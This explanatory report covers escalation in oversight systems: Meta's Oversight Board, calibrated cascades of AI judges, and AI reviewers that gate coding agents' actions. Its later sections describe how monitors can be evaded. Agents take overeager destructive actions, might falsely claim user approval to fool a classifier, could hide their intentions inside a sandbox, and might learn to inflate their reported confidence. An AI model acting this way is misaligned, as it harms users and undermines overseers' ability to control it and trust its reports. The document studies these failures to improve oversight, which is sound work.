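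The complaint that the Board is slow is harder to answer. It can issue an expedited decision within 30 days of accepting a case, but it did so only twice in 2024. Harmful posts tend to spread fastest in their first days, so a ruling after ten months can do little for the councillor. It mainly helps the targets of later deepfakes. The Board also asked Meta to prioritise AI content that people report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). If Meta does this well, it could catch the next such video within days.

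### Accounts, elections and AI moderators

The Board used to rule only on individual posts, although people had complained to it about disabled accounts since 2020. It published its first decision on a disabled account in June 2026. According to the digital rights group SMEX, the Board agreed with Meta that the account should stay disabled but called for clearer rules and fairer appeals.

In October 2026, the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised Meta for two failures around elections. Meta had removed an Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The Oversight Board (2026) replied that expert reviewers should have seen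 the Lula case. It also asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a programme in which people review decisions against influential accounts before they take effect.

Cross-check is an escalation rule based on stakes, and it has drawbacks. The Board found earlier that even rule-breaking posts by high-profile users could stay up for weeks or months while awaiting review. After the Board's recommendations, Meta cut the time for most of these reviews by 96%. A list of important accounts also has to be complete, because a missing account gets no extra protection, however much is at stake.

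Large language models will probably make more of Meta's moderation decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described a test in which such models detected fake celebrity accounts better than the company's existing software and human reviewers. By March 2026, Meta was beginning to use more advanced AI in moderation. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from about 0.10% of views in late 2025 to about 0.07% in the second quarter of 2026.

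The Board has also started to study these models. In July 2026, it published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, which found that leading models were less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board tested what chatbots write, and it has no power over the companies that make them. But a model with this leaning might also judge users' posts about those governments more harshly. The Board could check for this by giving the model the same post with the country's name changed.

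Meta also said in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure how much harmful content remains on its platforms. This measurement depends on who labels the posts. In late 2025, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from about 0.06% to 0.09% because Meta had changed how it trained its human reviewers. If similar models both moderate posts and label the sample used for measurement, harmful posts that both miss would stay on the platform and go uncounted. To catch these errors, people would need to label part of each sample without seeing the model's labels, and the Board could ask Meta to publish how often the two sets of labels differ.

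## AI judges that pass uncertain cases to stronger judges

Companies often use one AI model to judge the output of another, for example to pick the better of two draft replies to a customer. A strong judge makes fewer mistakes than a cheap one but can cost hundreds of times as much, so some companies use both in a cascade. The cheap judge goes first and attaches a confidence score to its verdict. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. If not, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. The last judge may abstain, in which case a person decides or the case stays undecided. Coverage is the share of cases that the cascade decides itself.

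An AI judge passes a case to a stronger judge when its confidence in its own verdict is too low. Language models often overestimate their accuracy, so a developer can't assume that a judge reporting 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed in *Trust or Escalate* how to set the confidence thresholds for escalation so that the system's verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate.

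### Measuring doubt with simulated annotators

The simplest confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to its own verdict. When GPT-4 Turbo predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, this score differed from the model's actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model to state its confidence worked no better.

Jung and colleagues instead had the judge imitate several people. In each prompt, they showed the model five past choices by one human annotator and asked it to predict that person's next choice. Suppose five simulated annotators prefer answer A with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%. The judge then picks A with 75% confidence, the average of the five. This method cut the average gap to 9.5 points for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 37 points to 7.5 for the much weaker Mistral 7B.

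Imitating real people explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, GPT-4 Turbo's gap still fell to 11 points. Most of the benefit apparently comes from asking the model several times with different examples, which a company can do even if it has no record of individual reviewers' choices.

### Setting the threshold

To state the guarantee, define:

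- f(x): the judge's verdict on case x
- y: the verdict that most human annotators give
- c(x): the judge's confidence
- λ: the confidence threshold
- α: the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people
- δ: the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails

The method chooses λ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(f(x) = y | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The δ is needed because the developer sets λ using a limited number of human-labelled cases, called calibration cases, and an unlucky set can make the judge look better than it is.

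The developer tries thresholds from the strictest down. At each one, the judge would decide n of the calibration cases and disagree with people in k of them. The developer finds the highest true disagreement rate that would still give k or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ. The search stops when this upper limit exceeds α, and the developer uses the last threshold that passed. Here is an example with 500 calibration cases and both α and δ set to 10%.

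| Threshold | Cases decided | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 44 | 11% | 13.3% |

The developer would choose a threshold of 0.90, and the judge would decide 40% of cases. At 0.80, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 10%. When Jung and colleagues relied on observed rates alone, GPT-4 Turbo met a 90% agreement target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

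*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a less demanding guarantee, which limits the average error rate across possible calibration sets. Each correct verdict adds α to a budget, each wrong one subtracts 1 − α, and the budget must end at 1 or more. In the example, a threshold of 0.80 passes because 276 correct verdicts and 24 wrong ones give 276 × 0.1 − 24 × 0.9 = 6. The judge can decide 300 cases instead of 200, but a company with an unlucky calibration set may get more errors than it wanted. The stricter guarantee seems better for a company that sets its threshold once and relies on it for a year.

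### Adding stronger judges

In the example, the first judge passes 300 of the 500 calibration cases to the second judge. The developer uses only those 300 to set the second judge's threshold, because they are probably harder than average. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the rates for each judge's own decisions, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's rate does. With three judges, the developer allows each threshold a δ/3 chance of failure, which keeps the total chance of failure at or below δ.

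Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo with δ set to 10%.

| Task | Target agreement | Runs that met the target | Coverage | Decided cases that reached GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% | 43.5% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% | 17.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo never met either target when it had to decide every case. On chatbot answers, its judgments matched people's about 78% of the time.

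The cascade was not always cheaper than asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every case, because each simulated annotator requires a separate model call. With five simulated annotators, the cascade's fees were 2.8 times as high. With one, they were about a third lower, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. With a target of 80%, the cascade's fees were 78.5% lower, and it decided 77.6% of cases.

None of these figures includes the time people spend on the remaining cases. At 63.2% coverage, 368 of every 1,000 comparisons are left. If a person spends two minutes on each, they take about 12 hours, so higher coverage may be worth more than lower fees.

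The cases on which the cascade abstains are also harder for people. In a sample of chatbot comparisons, on average 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the cascade gave a verdict, but only 82% did when it abstained, so one reviewer's opinion may not settle such a case.

### When higher confidence doesn't mean fewer mistakes

This way of setting thresholds can work for a judge that is equally overconfident everywhere, because the threshold ends up higher. But it assumes that the judge is less likely to be wrong when it is more confident. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that this is not always true, even for simulated annotators.

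A small neural network was trained to rank cases where people agree with the verdict above cases where they reject it. The table compares the two methods in a cascade of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The target was 85% agreement, which at least 90% of runs were supposed to meet.

| Dataset | Simulated annotators: runs that met the target | Coverage | Learned ranking: runs that met the target | Coverage |
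|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 34.1% | 94.8% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 51.8% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 45.8% | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 36.9% |

The learned ranking did better on every dataset but still fell short on two. On HH-RLHF, where people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies, it met the target only about half the time. Agreement fell short here even though, in theory, a search that stops at the first failed threshold should lose only coverage when confidence is a poor guide. The method also takes a lot of computation. With five simulated annotators and five examples each, it runs the judge 155 times per case, once for every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples.

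The assumption becomes less reliable when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. With two answers, the favourite always gets at least 50% of the judge's probability, but with 20 the judge spreads its probability over all of them, and the favourite's share is a weaker guide to whether people would agree. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 72B choosing among summaries. As the number of summaries rose from 5 to 20, the share of runs that met the target fell from 82% to 50%.

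Their solution is to make a shortlist first. Suppose that in 90 of 99 calibration cases, people's favourite was among the judge's top three. In a new case, a shortlist of three will then have at least a 90% chance of containing the favourite. The judge picks an answer from the shortlist only if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up. If that choice is right at least 90% of the time when the favourite is on the list, the judge should agree with people in at least 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the cases it decides. This assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable in those cases as in the ones the judge passes on.

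With ten answers and a target of 81%, GPT-OSS-120B met the target in 95% to 97% of runs when it used a shortlist, depending on the dataset, and in 72% to 79% when it didn't. With the shortlist, it also decided 64% to 72% of cases, up from 50% to 58%. A three-judge cascade using shortlists raised coverage on summaries from 70% to 81%, and GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the three models, handled only 29% of the decided cases.

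### What a cascade saves

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade with newer models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. The first judge, JEV, returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for the second judge, GPT-6 Astra. RewardBench contains mostly ordinary comparisons of answers, while JudgeBench tests harder questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. The last row is a live test on two other sets of difficult questions.

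| Test | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade saved the most where the cheap judge was already good. On harder questions, it kept nearly all of GPT-6's accuracy, but only by escalating most cases.

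On RewardBench, the cascade was more accurate than GPT-6 alone because a stronger judge also overturns some correct verdicts. In one JudgeBench comparison of 350 pairs, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 that JEV got wrong, and wrong on 9 of the 275 that JEV got right. This gives rough estimates of 80% for a and 3.3% for b in the break-even rule. If those rates applied to every case, escalating would do more harm than good whenever JEV's verdict had less than about a 4% chance of being wrong, even if GPT-6 were free.

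The first judge can account for most of the cost if it isn't much cheaper than the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version of Anthropic's system for screening conversations with its Claude models. The first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% to a second one that costs roughly three times as much per check, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost. Halving the number of escalations would save about 12%, while halving the price of the first classifier would save about 38%.

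### New kinds of cases

The guarantee holds only if later cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tried a mild change, calibrating the cascade on answers from some chatbots and testing it on answers from others. It still met the 85% target in 91% of runs, though coverage fell to 55.4%. But users asked both sets of chatbots similar kinds of questions. A company that calibrates its judge on refund requests can't count on the guarantee when customers start asking about a product recall.

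The guarantee can also fail for one group of cases while holding overall. If a cascade decides 900 requests in English with 5% errors and 100 in Welsh with 50% errors, its overall error rate is 9.5%, which satisfies a limit of 10%. Li, Miao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they chose one threshold for a mixture of tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge. The cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench.

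They recommend about 100 labelled cases for each type of work. In simulations with GPT-6 as the second judge, using 96 labels to set cautious, separate thresholds for the two tests reduced the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy to 0.6%. Separate thresholds help only with differences the company knows about. If nobody thinks to separate the Welsh requests, they will share a threshold with the English ones.

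### Wrong labels and confident errors

The guarantee covers only agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. If the people who label refund requests misunderstand the policy, the cascade will reproduce their mistake and still meet its target. In one of Li, Miao and colleagues' tests, the judges decided whether the supplied evidence supported an answer. A person rechecked 26 cases in which both JEV and GPT-6 disagreed with the label, and found the label wrong in 24.

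*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that comparing AI judges with a single label pooled from several people often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people in cases where the human raters disagreed. A company should therefore keep the individual labels and report its cascade's results separately for cases where its reviewers disagreed.

Confident errors are harder to deal with, because the cascade never escalates them. JEV was most vulnerable when the worse answer was more elaborately written. On such pairs, 7.9% of its verdicts with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. When it had to spot false claims in general answers without a reference text, its accuracy was 53.5% and its average confidence was 91%. The other two judges tested on that task did little better.

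Escalating confident errors may not fix them either, because AI judges can make the same mistakes as each other, as can different tiers of courts. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong in all but two of the 2,332 cases where JEV reported 100% confidence. People have to check a random sample of the accepted verdicts to find errors that both judges make with confidence.

### Escalating by risk as well as confidence

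The guarantee also counts every disagreement equally, whether the case concerns a greeting or a drug dose. *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the medical system that often asked for human review despite high confidence, takes stakes into account. One AI model chooses the medical roles a case needs, such as a nurse or a cardiologist, and another assigns them to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasons and whether the case should go to a higher tier.

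Any single agent can propose an escalation, but the next tier can refuse the case and return it with comments, so its review is partly discretionary. A final model reads all the opinions and gives the answer. No calibrated threshold controls these steps, so the system has no guarantee like the one from Jung and colleagues.

In tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored highest on all five medical safety benchmarks. On one about allocating scarce medical care, it scored 62.0%, against 57.1% for the best alternatives. On another, its lead of 0.7 points was smaller than the uncertainty in its own score.

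The researchers also removed agents from one tier at a time, and performance fell most for the first tier and least for the third. This is partly because the first tier had three agents and reviewed every case, while the third had one agent and reviewed few. But the order of the models also mattered. Putting the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it was almost as safe as using the strongest model everywhere, while putting the weakest first was less safe.

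That is the reverse of a normal cascade, which starts with the cheapest judge, probably because a weak first judge fails to recognise dangerous cases and so doesn't pass them to the stronger ones. Calibration reduces this risk by setting a stricter confidence threshold for a weak judge whose high-confidence verdicts are often wrong, so that it passes on more cases. Without calibration, a designer has more reason to put a capable model first.

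In a separate study of medical triage, advice from clinicians raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, reportedly without making any correct answers wrong. The clinicians therefore fixed a third of its errors (a = 0.33, b = 0).

### The judge's doubt and the loser's complaint

An appeal begins when the losing party challenges a decision, whereas a cascade escalates a case based on the first judge's own uncertainty. A cascade can escalate doubtful approvals as easily as doubtful refusals, so its review need not be one-sided. It can also escalate a case before the decision takes effect, without anyone having to appeal.

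When an AI judge passes on a case because it is unsure, the stronger judge gets no new facts, whereas a customer can report that a parcel recorded as delivered never came. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is unsure and flags the case for a person if it is still unsure afterward. Searching can supply missing public facts, but the web has no record of what arrived at the customer's door, and the judge wouldn't search if it were already confident.

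The two triggers therefore find different errors. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 100 refunds. In 60 cases the file is unclear, and the system is unsure enough to escalate. In the other 40, the file is clear but wrong, so the system doesn't escalate. If a fifth of those 40 customers appeal, the higher tier will review 68 of the errors, rather than the 60 it would get from the confidence trigger alone. The other 32 refusals stand unless a random check finds them.

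Incentives also affect the triggers differently. A customer has to spend time or money on an appeal, which discourages weak appeals, whereas a model gives up nothing by reporting doubt. If a developer rewards a model for handling more cases without help, it may learn to report high confidence. If all its scores rose together, recalibration would correct for this by raising the threshold. Recalibration would not help much if the model had learned to report equal confidence in its good and bad verdicts, because no threshold could then separate them.

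A successful appeal against a confident decision can reveal an error that the cascade could not have escalated. The company could then look for other confident decisions that relied on the same kind of evidence, such as a delivery record from the same courier, and send a sample of them to a person.

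## AI and human approval of coding agents' actions

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, where one bad command can delete months of work or publish a password. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before it edited a file or ran a command. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each put an AI reviewer between the agent and the user. This created a cascade with a person at the top, and there are now figures on how well people review the agent's actions.

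### The tiers of auto mode

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, and the constant clicking led people to stop reading them closely. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, instead sends each action through up to four tiers:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that only read or search, edits to files inside the project folder, and narrow types of command that the user has approved in advance.
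2. A fast classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If it blocks, the same model looks at the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If that stage blocks too, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides.

The classifier mainly targets "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user asked. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it starts deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

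Escalation to the top tier, the user, therefore depends on a count of refusals and not on a calibrated confidence threshold. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, but Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, says they usually mean that the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. In either case, it makes sense to ask the user.

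Auto mode began as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. When a run had no user to ask, the March version ended it after too many blocks. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

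The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not what the agent writes about them. Otherwise, an agent might falsely write that the user had approved a deletion, and the classifier might treat the claim as true. A higher court faces the same difficulty when it relies on the findings of a lower judge who slants the facts. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages from the classifier, because they may contain hostile instructions.

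Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands, it did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since restored a few facts without relying on the agent's account of them. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

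### A second look for blocks only

Anthropic published error rates for the first classifier stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The review is one-sided because the second stage reconsiders only the actions that the first stage blocked. Lifting a correct block adds a miss. The second stage lifted about 95% of the wrong blocks, but also about 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate on such actions for the two stages combined could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

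The trade can still be worthwhile because dangerous actions are rare. If the classifier checks 10,000 actions and 10 are dangerous, the second stage removes about 810 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile unless a dangerous action does more than about 800 times as much harm as a needless block. If 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous, the threshold would fall to about 80 times. A needless block usually makes the agent try another way, while a deleted customer database could easily be thousands of times worse. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

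Criminal law has a similar rule, since prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. In auto mode, a block corresponds to a conviction, so review can correct a wrong block but not a wrong approval. Unlike in criminal law, the mistake that goes uncorrected is usually the worse one. Anthropic compensates by making the first stage block on suspicion and relying on review to clear harmless actions, whereas criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt from the start.

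Reviewing approvals instead of blocks can add many wrong refusals. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,215 access requests with known answers. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved 1 request and wrongly refused 10. Adding a second model that checked only the approvals removed the one wrong approval but also rejected 171 correct ones. Only about 0.1% of the first model's approvals were wrong, far below the rate at which the escalation rule would recommend review by such an error-prone second model.

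### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't use the network. It has to ask for permission to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate AI agent that answers these requests in place of the user.

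OpenAI's internal use illustrates the effect of Auto-review. Out of 10,000 actions, the agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. The user got about one question per 3,300 actions instead of one per 14.

In tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of actions resulting from three serious kinds of prompt injection, but 90.2% when the test included other kinds, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. On a hard monitoring test, it scored 96.1%, where denying any one action in a sequence counted as a catch. The test cases were largely synthetic, so the 90.3% isn't comparable with the 83% of real overeager actions that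 auto mode caught.

OpenAI's reviewer also gets more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex interrupts the agent.

Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, which might act within the sandbox or make a request that looks harmless. A request to leave the sandbox is still a more reliable trigger for review than a model's report of its own doubt, because the sandbox stops an agent that tries to leave without asking. But if one in 1,000 of the 9,280 unreviewed actions put a security hole into the code, there would be about nine holes, more than the seven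 requests that Auto-review denied. Auto mode has a similar gap, since edits inside the project folder skip its classifier. Both designs need someone to check the finished code.

### People against the classifier

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The researchers also tested auto mode on the same commands.

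Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same.

If these testers had checked everything auto mode allowed, they would have caught 6 more commands, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had instead made the final decision on the 937 commands it blocked, 800 would have run. Users who are asked after three blocks might be more careful because they know something is wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

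Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the set-up probably made people look worse than they are. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different testers, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, these flaws would have to be very large to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

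Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people without a software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. In one version, a model handled the routine actions and escalated 10, including all 7 that overreached. People approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% when they had to decide on all 18 actions, so reducing the number of prompts did not visibly improve their decisions.

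Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since people may be happy with an action they never requested. In the version with the model, 84% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 30% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the 3% alone doesn't prove carelessness. The commands inserted in the experiment are better evidence of it. Users can also reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in plans.

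Still, a plan is easier to judge than an approval prompt. It comes at a natural pause, in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt interrupts other work and often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

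*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user can undo the action. It also cautions against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to approve actions that users accepted only because they were tired or rushed.

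### What makes a reviewer more capable

Court hierarchies are based on the assumption that higher tiers are more accurate. The testers were much less accurate than the classifier below them, so people working under those conditions shouldn't be the final check on individual commands. But the 13.6% figure comes from busy people reading commands they hadn't written, in a project that wasn't theirs. A security engineer who examines three doubtful commands a day could do far better.

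Users also know what they meant, which a more powerful model can't always work out. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. When the request is limited to the user's own files, the reviewer blocks the same action.

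Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules and had each product's reviewer judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With rules added | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
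| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger reviewing models did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code when the rules were missing. The high miss rates come from deliberately unclear tasks and don't describe ordinary use. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) created these tasks for an earlier test of auto mode, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Most actions that went too far also got through in that test, and many actions that changed something never reached the classifier, as Yang and colleagues note.

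Anthropic found the same weakness in the misses it examined from its own classifier. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some proposed code changes, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. According to the current documentation, permission has to name both the action and its target.

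The user therefore resembles the losing party in Shavell's model more than the appeals judge. The user has private knowledge that the reviewer needs, but isn't necessarily better at judging the case. Asking for this knowledge is most useful before the work starts. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the rules included from the beginning, the three agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. However, these rules came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will forget some.

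In a good design, the user would first say whose files and which servers the agent may touch and how much money it may spend, and then approve a plan. The classifier would check individual commands against those answers. When the answers don't cover a case, it would ask the user a specific question, such as "These 14 files belong to Priya. Delete them too?" Rare actions that nobody can undo, such as changes to a live customer database, should go to a person with the time and expertise to examine them properly.

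The reviewer also has to follow stated limits. Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says it can approve high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorised. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with the rules added, the reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

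In a few situations, the user is not the highest reviewer. A Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. In auto mode, the classifier blocks certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user approves them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This extra step seems reasonable given how readily the testers approved dangerous commands.

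### Limits on reviewer load

People who review agents' finished code may also become less strict with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

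The typical wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. But the agents may have improved during those seven months, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't separate the two explanations.

Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer suggests that how many actions the reviewer can check reliably can matter more than how many are escalated. If the reviewer stays reliable for only 10 of 125 actions, 56% of the dangerous ones get through even at the best escalation rate, compared with 69% when every action is escalated. If the reviewer stays reliable for 50, those figures fall to 22% and 39%. But Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter shifts alone would not have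 made them good reviewers.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends limiting how many reviews each person does in a given period at each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that limit, the report says the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people so that reviewers keep their skills.

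Reid and colleagues recommend finding the limit by planting known errors among the real requests and comparing the share of errors reviewers catch at their normal workload with the share they catch when they have plenty of time. This would also help with the question that Yu and colleagues couldn't answer, because the number of planted errors doesn't depend on how good the agents have become. A small test would give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so a company would have to pool results from many reviewers or keep testing for months.
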